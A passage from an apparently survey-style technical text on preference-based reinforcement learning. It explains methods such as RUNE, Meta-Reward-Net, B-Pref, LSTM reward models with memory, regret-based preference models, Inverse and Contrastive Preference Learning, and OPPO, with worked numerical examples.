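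Cropping is safe if the preferred segment is better throughout. But if a person rejected a segment because the robot fell at the end, a crop may leave out the fall but keep the label "worse", and the reward model then learns to give good strides lower rewards. The scripted labeller in these experiments added up rewards over the whole segment, so the tests provide little evidence of how often this would happen with people.

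### RUNE: exploring where the reward is uncertain

PEBBLE's agent explores for novelty only at the beginning. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method called RUNE, in which exploration continues during training and depends on what people have already answered. The agent's reward is

$$r^{\text{total}} = r^{\text{mean}} + \beta_t \, r^{\text{std}}$$

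where the first term is the average output of the three reward networks and the second is the standard deviation of their outputs. The weight β starts at 0.05 and shrinks over time. If the networks rate a step at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 and the bonus adds a little over 0.01. The bonus is tiny, but it draws the agent towards behaviour that the existing labels don't cover, and clips of that behaviour can then go to the labeller.

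Paying the agent to go where the networks disagree is reasonable only while labelling continues, because the next answers can correct the reward there.

In 14 comparisons across seven Meta-World tasks, adding RUNE never lowered the final success rate and usually raised it. But some of the gains rest on very little evidence. With 500 labels on Door Close, success rose from 80% to 100%, but the 80% had a standard deviation of 40 points over five runs, which is what four complete successes and one complete failure would produce. The later *UBP2* (2026) plans ahead using a score that combines expected return with uncertainty about the reward, the environment's behaviour and the value estimates. On most tasks, it succeeded earlier than planners and other agents without this uncertainty bonus.

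### Meta-Reward-Net: checking the value function against the labels

In all these systems the labels affect the agent only through the reward model. Liu, Bai and colleagues, in *Meta-Reward-Net* (2022), also used them to check the Q-function. They applied the Bradley-Terry formula to Q-values instead of summed rewards:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{Q_1}}{e^{Q_1} + e^{Q_2}}$$

Here Q₁ and Q₂ are the Q-values of the first state and action in each segment. The program copies the Q-function and trains the copy for one step on the current rewards. It then measures how well the copy predicts the labels and differentiates through that training step to find how different rewards would have improved the predictions. It adjusts the reward model in that direction before updating the real Q-function. The program also still trains the reward model with the ordinary loss on summed rewards.

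The method outperformed PEBBLE and SURF when labels were few, and it learned a more accurate Q-function than PEBBLE. Liu and colleagues justify the formula by treating a Q-value as the expected return of the segment, but this is only roughly true. A Q-value covers everything up to the end of the episode and assumes the agent follows its current policy after the first action. Two segments that start with the same state and action therefore get the same Q-value, even if the robot falls over in one of them. The ordinary loss can still distinguish them, which may be one reason the method needs it as well as the Q-value formula.

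### B-Pref: labellers that make mistakes

Nearly all the label counts so far come from a scripted labeller that never errs. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark to find out what happens with less perfect answers. It has two walking tasks, two Meta-World tasks and six scripted labellers:

| Labeller | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the segment with the higher true return |
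| Stoc | Picks at random, with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry model |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both segments have low returns |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the returns are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to later steps |

The Myopic labeller imitates a person who mostly remembers how a clip ended. It multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step that remains in the segment, so in a 50-step segment the last ten steps carry about two-thirds of the total weight and the first carries almost none.

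PEBBLE beat the PPO version of the 2017 method in most settings. Both learned well from Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, the two labellers that give wrong answers. On Quadruped, agents learned more from Equal and Skip than from Oracle. A forced choice between two nearly identical segments is correct according to the true reward, but it trains the reward model to separate behaviours that hardly differ.

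Lee and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of wrong labels by softening them, so that a preferred segment counted as 0.95 instead of 1. The gain was marginal. They describe this as following the 2017 method, but the correction that Ibarz and colleagues wrote out changes the predicted probability, not the label. For a wrong label on a pair whose predicted reward totals differ by 10, the 2017 correction limits the loss to about 3. With the softened label the loss is about 9.5, and training still pushes the model strongly toward the wrong answer. The benchmark result is therefore not evidence that the original correction fails.

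Results from Atari were also less worrying. Ibarz and colleagues found that error rates of 5% to 10% had little effect in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge. The 2017 correction and the larger number of labels may each explain some of the difference. Ibarz and colleagues' full schedule had 6,800 labels, while the benchmark's walking tasks used at most 2,000. With fewer labels, there are fewer correct answers to outweigh each wrong one. Methods that save labels therefore need more accurate labellers, and pseudo-labelling could add to the errors by copying a mistake onto similar pairs.

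In the benchmark, asking more questions early, as Christiano et al. (2017) did, or more questions late made little difference compared with asking at a steady rate. On Quadruped, asking about uncertain pairs worked better than asking about random ones, even though the Equal labeller called more of the uncertain pairs ties.

All six scripted labellers base their answers on a known reward, and all but Myopic weight every timestep equally. Researchers can use them to test how well a method works when some answers are careless. But people may also judge by different criteria from the script's, and changing the error rate can't simulate that.

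### AI models as labellers

An AI model can also save human time by answering the questions. *VARP* (2025) trains agents on preferences from a vision-language model, a network that takes in images as well as text. Such a model could answer the 50,000 questions of a hard Meta-World task, which would take a person 67 hours. But its mistakes may be harder to deal with than those of the Mistake labeller, because they need not be random. If the model misreads a scene the same way every time, collecting more labels will only reinforce the error.

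Language models can also create comparisons from written records. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) used this approach to learn a reward for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from records of 25,370 stays in intensive care. An open-weight language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read the discharge summary for each stay and scored the patient's course from 1, for a rapid and possibly avoidable death, to 5, for a good recovery. It also rated from 0 to 1 how much the summary revealed about the treatment of sepsis. Three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries, but only to check the model's reliability.

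The program turned the scores into comparisons, in which the stay with the higher score wins. From there, the preference model is the one from 2017, with the return of a stay as the plain sum of its step rewards. The training loss adds two refinements:

$$\text{loss} = w \, \ln\!\left(1 + e^{\,m - (R_1 - R_2)}\right)$$

With w = 1 and m = 0, this is the ordinary loss for a pair in which the first stay is preferred. The margin m requires a larger gap between the returns when the scores are further apart. The weight w sets how much the whole pair counts in training and does not weight individual steps within a stay. It is the difference in scores multiplied by the two relevance ratings. For stays that scored 5 and 2, with ratings of 0.9 and 0.5, w is 3 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 1.35.

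Tan and colleagues then trained a treatment policy offline. In their evaluation, the policy was associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock than policies trained on outcome-based rewards, with similar mortality. These results are estimates from past records, since the policy was not used to treat any patients.

Each stay covers at most 72 hours in four-hour steps, so one score has to account for up to 18 decisions about fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The discharge summary also describes what happened after those 72 hours. The formula weights every step equally in explaining the score, even if what decided the score was the first dose of a drug or a complication a week later that none of the decisions caused.

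## Early et al. (2022): reward models that remember earlier steps

The reward models so far give a step the same reward whatever happened before it, except that those in the Atari experiments see about a quarter-second of frames. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) removed this restriction by adding a memory that changes at every step and affects the reward. They also trained their networks on the exact returns of whole trajectories, calculated by a script, instead of on human comparisons.

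### A treasure that needs a key

One of their test tasks, called Key, takes place in a square one unit wide. The agent has 100 steps and moves about 0.1 units in each. It picks up a key in a zone near the bottom of the square, and there is a treasure zone near the top. Each step in the treasure zone earns a reward of 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if it doesn't. The state includes only the agent's x and y position, not whether it has the key.

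Suppose one agent collects the key, goes to the treasure and stays there for 40 steps, which gives a return of 40. Another agent passes through the same positions in reverse order, so it spends 40 steps at the treasure before it reaches the key, and its return is 0. A Markovian reward model has to predict the same return for both, because it adds up the same numbers in a different order. If the two trajectories are equally common in the training data, its best prediction is 20, which is wrong by 20 every time, and more labels or a bigger network would not reduce the error.

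In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) call this problem state aliasing, meaning that two histories end in the same observation but should receive different rewards.

### Adding a hidden state

Early and colleagues add a hidden state, h, to the formula for the return:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \hat r(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

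G is the return of a trajectory with T steps. The function δ calculates the new hidden state from the previous hidden state, the latest state and the latest action. In Key, h starts at 0, and δ changes it to 1 when the agent enters the key zone and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The reward is 1 if the agent is in the treasure zone and h is 1, and 0 otherwise. The labelling script contains these rules, but the reward model has to learn its own versions of δ, r̂ and the starting value of h from the labels.

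The hidden state can represent something in the world that a viewer sees but the environment state omits, like the key, or something in the viewer's mind. Early and colleagues give the example of customers rating a holiday, who may be influenced mostly by its most intense moment and its ending. An agent trained on such ratings might learn to focus on those two moments, and the paper leaves open whether it should.

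The formula covers both cases as long as the hidden state affects only the reward and not what happens next in the environment. A key that also opened a door would break this condition.

### Labels on bags, none on the items

Learning step rewards from a label on the whole trajectory is a case of multiple instance learning, in which the training data comes in bags of items and only the bags have labels. Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), in *Multiple Instance Learning*, illustrate it with drug discovery. A molecule can take many shapes, and perhaps only one of them produces the desired effect. Chemists can test whether the molecule works but can't observe the effect of each shape, so the molecule is a labelled bag of unlabelled shapes. Similarly, a trajectory is a bag of steps labelled with its return, and the step rewards are the missing item labels.

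The simplest methods assume that a single positive item makes the whole bag positive, which is not enough for Key. The survey's example of beach photographs is closer to Key, because a program has to find both sand and water. Sand alone could be a desert and water alone could be the sea. Key differs from this example in that the order matters as well.

Carbonneau and colleagues also report that the best method for labelling bags is rarely the best for labelling items, because mistakes on individual items often leave the bag's label unchanged. This is another form of the credit assignment problem, and it caused trouble for the first network Early and colleagues tried.

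### Three versions of the network

All three versions use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that learns what to keep in its memory and what to discard. Its memory is h, and its update rule is δ.

The final-state LSTM comes from *In Defense of LSTMs for addressing Multiple Instance Learning Problems* (Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars, 2019). The LSTM reads every item in the bag, and a small network then predicts the bag's label from the LSTM's final memory. Wang and colleagues tested it on bags of handwritten digits that counted as positive only if they contained both a 3 and a 6. The LSTM was wrong 6.4% of the time, while three competing methods were wrong 27% to 29%.

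On trajectories, this version predicts a return but no step rewards, so Early and colleagues worked these out afterwards. They applied the small network to the memory after each step, treated its output g as the return so far, and took differences:

$$\hat r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}, \qquad g_0 = 0$$

*RUDDER* (2018) had already used differences between an LSTM's successive predictions to move delayed rewards to earlier steps. But its LSTM learns to predict the return at every step, whereas the final-state LSTM is trained only on its last prediction, so its earlier predictions can be almost anything. If the predictions are 0, 30, −10 and 40, the step rewards are the differences 30, −40 and 50, which add up to the correct return of 40 but are meaningless individually.

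The per-step LSTM fixes this by predicting a reward from its memory at each step and summing the rewards to get the return. Training now adjusts the rewards themselves, but still only through their sum.

In the per-step LSTM, everything that affects the reward has to pass through the memory, including the agent's current position. The third version adds a skip connection, which feeds the current step's features directly into the small network alongside the memory, so the memory only has to hold what happened earlier. Early and colleagues limited the memory to two numbers in every version because they knew that two were enough for their tasks. The skip connection is especially useful with such a small memory, and its advantage might shrink with a larger memory.

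### Five tasks

The researchers tested the networks on Key and four other tasks in which the state leaves out something that matters:

- **Timer:** each step in the treasure zone costs 1 during the first 50 steps and earns 1 after that.
- **Moving:** the treasure zone slides left and right at a constant speed.
- **Charger:** the treasure pays more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone, up to 1 per step after 50 steps of charging.
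- **Lunar Lander:** a spacecraft has to land on a pad, stay there for 50 steps, then take off and hover.

For each of the four treasure tasks, Early et al. generated 5,000 trajectories of random actions. For Lunar Lander, they used 9,762 trajectories from agents trained on the true reward. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted returns, then of the predicted step rewards. Lunar Lander uses different units, so its figures are comparable only with each other.

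| Task | Markovian model | Final-state LSTM | Per-step LSTM | Skip-connection LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 130.8 / 0.217 | 3.15 / 101.8 | 7.31 / 0.263 | 0.61 / 0.073 |
| Moving | 22.2 / 0.068 | 13.0 / 3.033 | 11.1 / 0.069 | 5.31 / 0.026 |
| Key | 7.76 / 0.011 | 0.36 / 0.010 | 0.49 / 0.002 | 0.39 / 0.001 |
| Charger | 7.78 / 0.025 | 0.69 / 0.037 | 0.63 / 0.005 | 0.13 / 0.001 |
| Lunar Lander | 2.30 / 7.48 | 0.42 / 120.2 | 1.22 / 9.34 | 0.50 / 7.37 |

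Every LSTM predicted returns better than the Markovian model on every task. On Timer, the Markovian model was typically off by about 11 points and the skip-connection LSTM by less than one.

The final-state LSTM predicted Timer returns fairly well, but its step rewards were typically off by about 10, when the true rewards are only −1, 0 or 1. The per-step LSTM avoided these large errors, but on Timer and Moving its step rewards were no more accurate than the Markovian model's. Only the skip-connection LSTM predicted both returns and step rewards better than the Markovian model in all four treasure tasks.

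The Lunar Lander results are weaker than they look because Early and colleagues trained ten networks of each kind but averaged only the five with the lowest reward errors. They left out the rest because many runs got stuck at a return error of about 2.1. A developer without the true rewards could still detect most of these failures from the return error, but would have to train extra networks to make up for them.

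### Why the agent needs the memory too

A reward that depends on the past creates a new problem for the agent. Halfway between the key and the treasure, the agent should go down if it doesn't have the key and up if it does. A policy that receives only the agent's position can't make this choice depend on the key. A Q-function with the same input gives the treasure zone the same value in both cases, although the zone is worth a lot with the key and nothing without it.

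Early and colleagues therefore add the reward model's memory to the agent's state. At each step the LSTM updates its memory, and the agent receives its position, the two memory numbers and the predicted reward. The memory resets at the start of each episode. If the memory holds everything relevant, the reward is Markovian again for the agent, so ordinary algorithms work without changes. They used DQN for the treasure tasks and SAC for Lunar Lander.

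The agent could instead receive its entire history, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of an episode. In *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024) model a person whose unobserved internal state affects their scores or comparisons. They show that if an algorithm treats the whole history as the state, one term in its performance guarantee grows exponentially too. Their own algorithms avoid this by using the fact that the environment is still Markovian and only the feedback depends on the past.

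In the experiments, agents trained on the true reward without the hidden state did poorly. Agents that used the skip-connection LSTM generally came closest in performance to those given both the true reward and the true hidden state, and did better than them on Timer and Lunar Lander. In Lunar Lander, agents using any of the three LSTMs learned to land and stay on the pad, but only those using the skip-connection LSTM reliably learned to hover afterwards.

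The reason may be reward shaping, as in some of the 2017 results. The true reward is the same throughout the hover zone, but the learned reward was higher in the upper half, where the craft is less likely to drop out of the zone. The learned reward also formed a funnel of intermediate values between the pad and the zone. These differences probably helped the agent, though they count as errors in the table, where the skip-connection LSTM did no better on Lunar Lander than the Markovian model.

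The team did not train any agents on the Markovian model's rewards. The results therefore show that an agent needs the hidden state and that the skip-connection LSTM is the best of the three, but they do not show how much an agent gains from a reward model with memory.

Early et al. also fitted each reward model once, before the agent started training. In an online system such as PEBBLE, every refit would change the LSTM's memory as well as the reward, so the program would have to rerun the LSTM over each stored episode from the beginning to update the memory values in the replay buffer.

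### When the memory is wrong

In Key, the best skip-connection LSTM had a memory of just two numbers, which makes it easy to plot. The memory clearly separated steps with the key from steps without it. But the model failed one of the researchers' hand-written tests, in which the agent goes to the treasure without the key and stays there. The memory gradually drifted into the region for agents that have the key, so an agent could in principle exploit the model by waiting at the treasure.

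Early and colleagues suspect that their training data is at fault. They had filtered the random trajectories so that half reached the treasure with the key, a quarter collected the key but never reached the treasure, and a quarter never found the key. Very few of these trajectories can have spent long at the treasure without the key. The filter also relied on knowing that the key matters, which the reward model is supposed to learn from the data.

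Collecting more comparisons doesn't necessarily correct errors in what a reward model remembers. Zolnouri and Cayci study a related method, which first learns how a hidden state changes and then learns a reward from comparisons. Part of their bound on the reward error shrinks with more comparisons, but another part depends on how accurate the model of the hidden state is, and more comparisons don't reduce it. Their guarantee also requires the effect of earlier hidden states to fade fairly quickly. Key doesn't meet this condition, because an agent that picks up the key keeps it for the rest of the episode.

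To imitate human mistakes, Early and colleagues swapped return labels between trajectories in the four treasure tasks. Except on Timer's step rewards, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the skip-connection LSTM did as badly as the Markovian model with perfect labels. The LSTM seems much more robust than PEBBLE, which often did badly when 10% of comparisons were wrong, though part of the difference may be that some swaps change nothing. In Key, half the trajectories have a return of zero, so about a quarter of random swaps exchange one zero for another.

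### Exact returns and equal weights

The main limitation is that a script, rather than a person, labelled the trajectories. It gave the exact return of each one, and training minimised the squared difference between the true and predicted returns. Such labels are far more informative than comparisons, and Early and colleagues chose them because they are simple to learn from. They left comparisons and human labels for future work.

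Adapting the formula for comparisons only requires replacing r̂(s, a) with r̂(s, a, h) in each segment's sum; the Bradley-Terry model stays the same. But a few hundred human choices may not contain enough information to train a memory, especially if the clips are short. A two-second clip of an agent at the treasure doesn't show whether it picked up the key earlier. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) later trained the LSTM on human comparisons as a baseline for Preference Transformer.

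Every step still counts equally in the sum, but with a memory, this hardly limits which judgements the model can fit. Suppose someone watches four good strides and a fall, and judges the clip at −1 because of the fall alone. The memory can keep track of the total so far, so the network can give each stride a reward of 1 and the fall −5, which sum to −1. Likewise, a network with a large enough memory could fit practically any way of judging a trajectory. The memory solves the problem of the missing key but, if anything, makes credit assignment harder, because the network has more ways to reach the right total.

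Early and colleagues considered transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, but thought them an unnatural fit and did not test them. A transformer relates the steps of a sequence directly to each other and carries no hidden state from step to step, so nothing in it corresponds to h. This objection makes most sense for the agent, which needs a compact summary of the past to add to its state. It matters less for the reward, which a program can calculate from the recorded steps when needed. A year later, however, Kim and colleagues built their reward model on a transformer, and the agents in their main experiments had no memory.

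## Knox et al. (2022): judging segments by regret instead of summed reward

Early and colleagues gave the reward model a memory but still assumed that people compare clips by their summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) questioned that assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Suppose one clip shows a fast car heading straight for a brick wall and ends just before the crash, while another shows the car escaping an almost certain crash with only a scrape. The scrape is the only damage in either clip, so the first clip has the higher summed reward, but most people would probably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by how well the agent decided rather than by its summed reward.

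### Regret and advantage

Let V*(s) be the most reward that an agent could still collect from state s if it acted perfectly from then on. In a task without chance or discounting, the regret of a segment is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - R - V^*(s_{\text{end}})$$

where R is the reward collected during the segment. Regret is the amount that the agent's choices cost it. It is zero if every action was the best available, and positive otherwise.

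Suppose segment X starts in a state worth 4, collects −1 and ends in a state worth 5. Its regret is 4 − (−1) − 5 = 0, because the agent gave up one point to reach a state worth one point more. Segment Y starts in a state worth 9, collects 0 and ends in a state worth 6. Its regret is 9 − 0 − 6 = 3, because the agent moved to a state worth three points less and collected nothing in return. Y is better by summed reward (0 against −1), but X is better by regret (0 against 3).

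Knox and colleagues keep the Bradley-Terry formula but put regrets in place of the summed rewards:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1))}}$$

The probability that a person prefers X to Y is then 0.95, compared with 0.27 under summed reward. The two models give the same probability if both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task, because the start values cancel and no reward remains to be collected.

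Chance requires a more general definition. A one-dollar lottery ticket with one chance in 1,000 of paying $100 is a bad purchase even if it wins. To judge the decision and ignore the luck, Knox and colleagues use the advantage function:

$$A^*(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s)$$

Here Q*(s, a) is the agent's expected return if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. Buying the ticket has an advantage of −0.90, whether or not it wins. A segment's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed.

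### How people chose in a delivery game

To test the idea, Knox and colleagues recruited people on Mechanical Turk to judge clips of a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move costs 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Coins add 1, and roadblocks subtract 1. Participants learned these values as dollar amounts and drove the van themselves before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

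Regret predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57 on held-out comparisons, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the typical probability assigned to a person's actual answer was about 57%, 54% and 50%, so neither model predicted individual answers well. Some of the loss was unavoidable because people could call a tie, and the loss on a tie is at least 0.69 whatever the prediction.

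Another test used pairs of routes with the same difference in summed reward. People tended to prefer the route that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This is stronger evidence than the small gap in loss, because it shows that people considered something summed reward leaves out.

More recent human evidence also supports the regret model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2022 paper, trained people to judge segments by either regret or summed reward in the delivery game, then tested them in an unfamiliar spaceship game. The regret model fitted the preferences of untrained people better than the summed-reward model fitted those of people trained in summed reward. Training people to calculate regret did not make them follow it more closely in the new game. The researchers suspect that the calculation tired them, and the untrained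 group already fitted the regret model well enough to leave little room for improvement.

Each group in that experiment had only ten people, and all these studies used grid worlds with rewards that the participants had been taught. The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions when they see them. A person who can see the whole map can work out roughly which route is best, but someone watching a six-jointed robot may have no idea what the best torque would be. The delivery map tested this assumption a little, since Knox and colleagues designed it so that bad moves were obvious but the best ones often were not.

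### Recovering the reward

Knox and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments, labels based on regret always determine a reward that leads to the same best policies as the true one. Labels based on summed reward can fail to do so in three situations.

Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal odds. A labeller who adds up rewards and never makes mistakes prefers a win to the safe option and the safe option to a loss. This labeller would give the same answers if a win were worth 9, although the gamble would no longer be worth taking. A labeller who judges by regret would prefer the gamble when a win is worth 11, even if the gamble loses, and the safe option when a win is worth 9.

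Tasks that can end early cause a more practical problem, because comparing equally long segments can't show whether a constant has been added to every step's reward. If each step on the way to a goal has a reward of -1, adding 2 makes it +1, and the best policy is then never to reach the goal. This may partly explain why researchers, including Christiano et al. in 2017, often make every run the same length. The last problem arises when segments contain only one step, because their summed reward doesn't depend on how much later rewards are discounted.

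In tests on 100 random versions of the delivery task, a script labelled pairs of segments by either regret or summed reward, and the matching model learned from those labels. The regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often at every dataset size. With human labels, it did so more often with roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, but from about 180 upwards both models always reached near-optimal behaviour. The regret model's main advantage is therefore that it needs fewer labels, at least on this small map.

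If anything, the comparison gave summed reward an advantage. The researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to help the summed-reward model, because without them it produced worse behaviour than choosing actions at random. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later found that the rewards learned from people trained to judge by summed reward were also comparatively poor.

The main practical objection to regret is that it depends on V*, which depends on the reward still being learned. Each adjustment to the reward can change the best policy and therefore every segment's regret, and solving the task again each time would be far too slow.

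Knox and colleagues avoided this by approximating V*. They described the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as brick, coins and sheep. For each policy in a set prepared in advance, they calculated how much of each feature the policy would encounter from every state. Multiplying these amounts by the current weights and adding the results gives the policy's return without new simulation, and the highest return in the set is the estimate of V*. This works only if the features are known and the set includes good policies, which is hard to arrange for a robot that sees through a camera.

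### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret, the standard method shouldn't work as well as it does. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). Training with the usual loss fits a function of each step whose sum over a segment predicts people's choices. If those choices depend on regret, the function is the advantage, not the reward. Developers then call it a reward model and train an agent to maximise its sum.

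The mistake is harmless if the highest learned advantage in every state is exactly 0. The advantages along any sequence of actions then total at most 0, and an agent reaches that maximum by taking the best action at every step, as it should. It may even learn faster, because each reward immediately shows how good the action was. In simulations, agents learned from the advantage with less experience than from the true reward. This fits the 2017 results, in which agents trained on a learned reward sometimes did better than agents trained on the true one.

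A learned advantage is only approximate, however, and the comparisons don't determine its level. If it is 0.2 too high everywhere, the best action gets a reward of 0.2 instead of 0. An agent can then drive in circles and collect reward forever without reaching its destination. If the level is too low, every extra step lowers the total reward, so the agent tries to end the task early. Using the advantage as a reward changed performance in 75 of 1,080 small simulated runs. In 73 of those 75, the direction of this bias correctly predicted whether performance would improve or worsen.

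Training the reward model on segments that continue after the task has ended, with nothing further happening, brings the highest advantages closer to 0 but does not remove the bias completely. Choosing the action with the highest advantage avoids the problem, since adding the same constant to every action's advantage doesn't change which is highest. It also makes the second stage of training unnecessary.

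The same reasoning applies to chatbot training. Developers usually train a chatbot as though each reply were a separate task, ignoring how it affects the rest of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the learned score is a reward, but it makes sense if the score is an advantage, which already includes the later consequences.

### When the viewer is wrong about the world

The regret model also assumes that the viewer knows how the environment works. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A person prefers a clip in which the robot moves left because they wrongly believe that a robot leaving the left edge will reappear on the right, next to the treasure. An algorithm that uses the real map and assumes the person knows it too will infer that the person likes the left edge for its own sake.

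They propose the bootstrapped return instead:

$$B(\sigma) = R + V(s_{\text{end}})$$

Here V is the reward the person expects after the clip, even if that expectation is wrong. The program learns the reward and V as separate functions, so V can capture the mistaken belief about the left edge. Developers can then discard V and keep the reward. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two assumptions about how people's preferences fit together, the resulting reward matches people's goals even if their beliefs are wrong. The method also works if people judge clips by summed reward alone, because V can then be 0 everywhere.

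*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adopts the same model of choice. Bootstrapped return can disagree with regret even when the person's expectations are correct. In that case, segment X scores −1 + 5 = 4 and segment Y scores 0 + 6 = 6, so bootstrapped return favours Y while regret favours X. They differ because only regret assumes that people make allowances for where the agent started. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that both segments in a pair start from the same state, so the start value cancels out and comparisons can't show which model is right.

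### Inverse Preference Learning: reading the reward from the Q-function

Four methods from 2023 train an agent without a separate reward network, for different reasons, and only one relies on regret. Hejna and Sadigh (2023) keep summed reward in *Inverse Preference Learning*. They are concerned that errors in a reward network spread to the Q-function and then to the policy.

Once a Q-function has fitted its usual target, r + γV(s′), the reward is simply what remains after subtracting the discounted value of the next state:

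$$\hat r(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \gamma V(s')$$

If an action has a Q-value of 10, the next state is worth 9 and γ is 0.99, the implied reward is 10 − 8.91, or 1.09. The program adds up these implied rewards for each segment and applies the standard Bradley-Terry formula to the sums. It then adjusts the Q-function until the sums fit the labels. Unlike Meta-Reward-Net, which also checked Q-values against the labels, it doesn't need a reward network.

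This step alone would fit the comparisons but might not lead to good behaviour. The program therefore alternates it with an update from a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which moves V towards the value of the best actions. The main experiments used implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline algorithm that avoids relying on actions outside the recorded data. The policy then learns to favour recorded actions whose Q-value is high compared with V.

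The method also has to control the level of the rewards. Adding 1 to every implied reward doesn't affect the comparisons, but it raises the Q-values by 100 when γ is 0.99, so the Q-values could keep growing during training. Hejna and Sadigh add a penalty on the square of the implied rewards to keep them near zero. Removing the penalty lowered the score on one hopping-robot dataset from 74 to 10.

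On six of eight offline datasets with human comparisons, the method matched or beat the team's own reward network with IQL. Its results also varied less between runs. It used about 279,000 network weights, compared with 348,000 for the version with a reward network and 2.9 million for Preference Transformer. But it didn't consistently need fewer labels. On scripted Meta-World tasks with 500 to 4,000 comparisons, the two approaches performed about equally well overall. Its training was sometimes less stable, because the implied reward keeps changing while the policy improves.

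### Contrastive Preference Learning: from regret to a policy

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from regret and remove the Q-function as well. They use a version of reinforcement learning, known as maximum entropy, in which the agent also earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied. The best policy then has a simple relationship to the advantage:

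$$A^*(s, a) = \alpha \ln \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The policy π* gives the probability of each action, and α sets the size of the bonus. With α at 1, actions with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 have advantages of −0.22 and −1.61. The policy's probabilities determine the advantages, so there is no need to calculate V* or a separate advantage. The advantages in a state can't all drift up or down together, because the probabilities there must add up to 1.

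For each segment, the program adds up the log-probabilities of the recorded actions:

$$L = \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

It then trains the policy to give the preferred segment, marked +, a higher total than the rejected one, marked −:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \frac{e^{L^+}}{e^{L^+} + e^{\lambda L^-}}$$

For example, suppose each segment has two steps and α, γ and λ all equal 1. If the policy gives each action in the preferred segment a probability of 0.5, the product of those probabilities is 0.25. If it gives the rejected actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 0.125. The predicted preference is then 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.125), or about 0.67. Training raises it by making the preferred actions more likely relative to the rejected ones.

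In practice λ has to be below 1. Otherwise the policy could make all the recorded actions unlikely, as long as the rejected ones became even less likely, and choose actions that appear nowhere in the data. With λ at 0.5, raising L⁺ and L⁻ by the same amount lowers the loss, which keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour. Hejna and colleagues usually first trained the policy to imitate the recorded segments, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

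They tested the method on six Meta-World tasks, using recordings from policies that succeeded about half the time. With one comparison for every two segments, it beat the other offline methods on five of the six tasks when the agent received the state as numbers. When the agent received images, it did about as well as a reward model followed by IQL, while training 1.6 times as fast with less than a quarter of the weights. A script supplied the labels by estimating regret from a fully trained agent, so the results show that the method works when the regret model is true but don't show whether people judge segments by regret.

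Results with human labels were mixed. Hejna and colleagues took the 100 or 500 comparisons per dataset collected for Preference Transformer and first trained a predictor on them to label many more pairs. Their method scored 109 on one hopping dataset, against 87 for Preference Transformer, but 48 on a walking dataset, against 77. Hejna and colleagues learned that one person had labelled the walking data by rules planned in advance, and they suspect that those rules did not follow regret. If so, which preference model is better depends partly on the instructions a labeller follows, as it probably did in Christiano et al. (2017).

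*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the method to train policies that must also be safe. Replacing reward with regret does not solve the credit assignment problem, because one label still credits every action in the preferred segment equally, apart from discounting, and the Meta-World segments contained 64 actions. More comparisons per segment generally helped.

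### OPPO and DPPO: learning from whole segments

Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reward*, argue that a single number per step may not carry enough information about what people want. Their method, OPPO (offline preference-guided policy optimization), trains one network to summarise a whole trajectory as a list of numbers, and a policy to reproduce the trajectory from that summary. Training also learns an ideal summary by moving it closer to those of preferred trajectories and away from those of rejected ones. The agent then acts by using the policy with the ideal summary as input.

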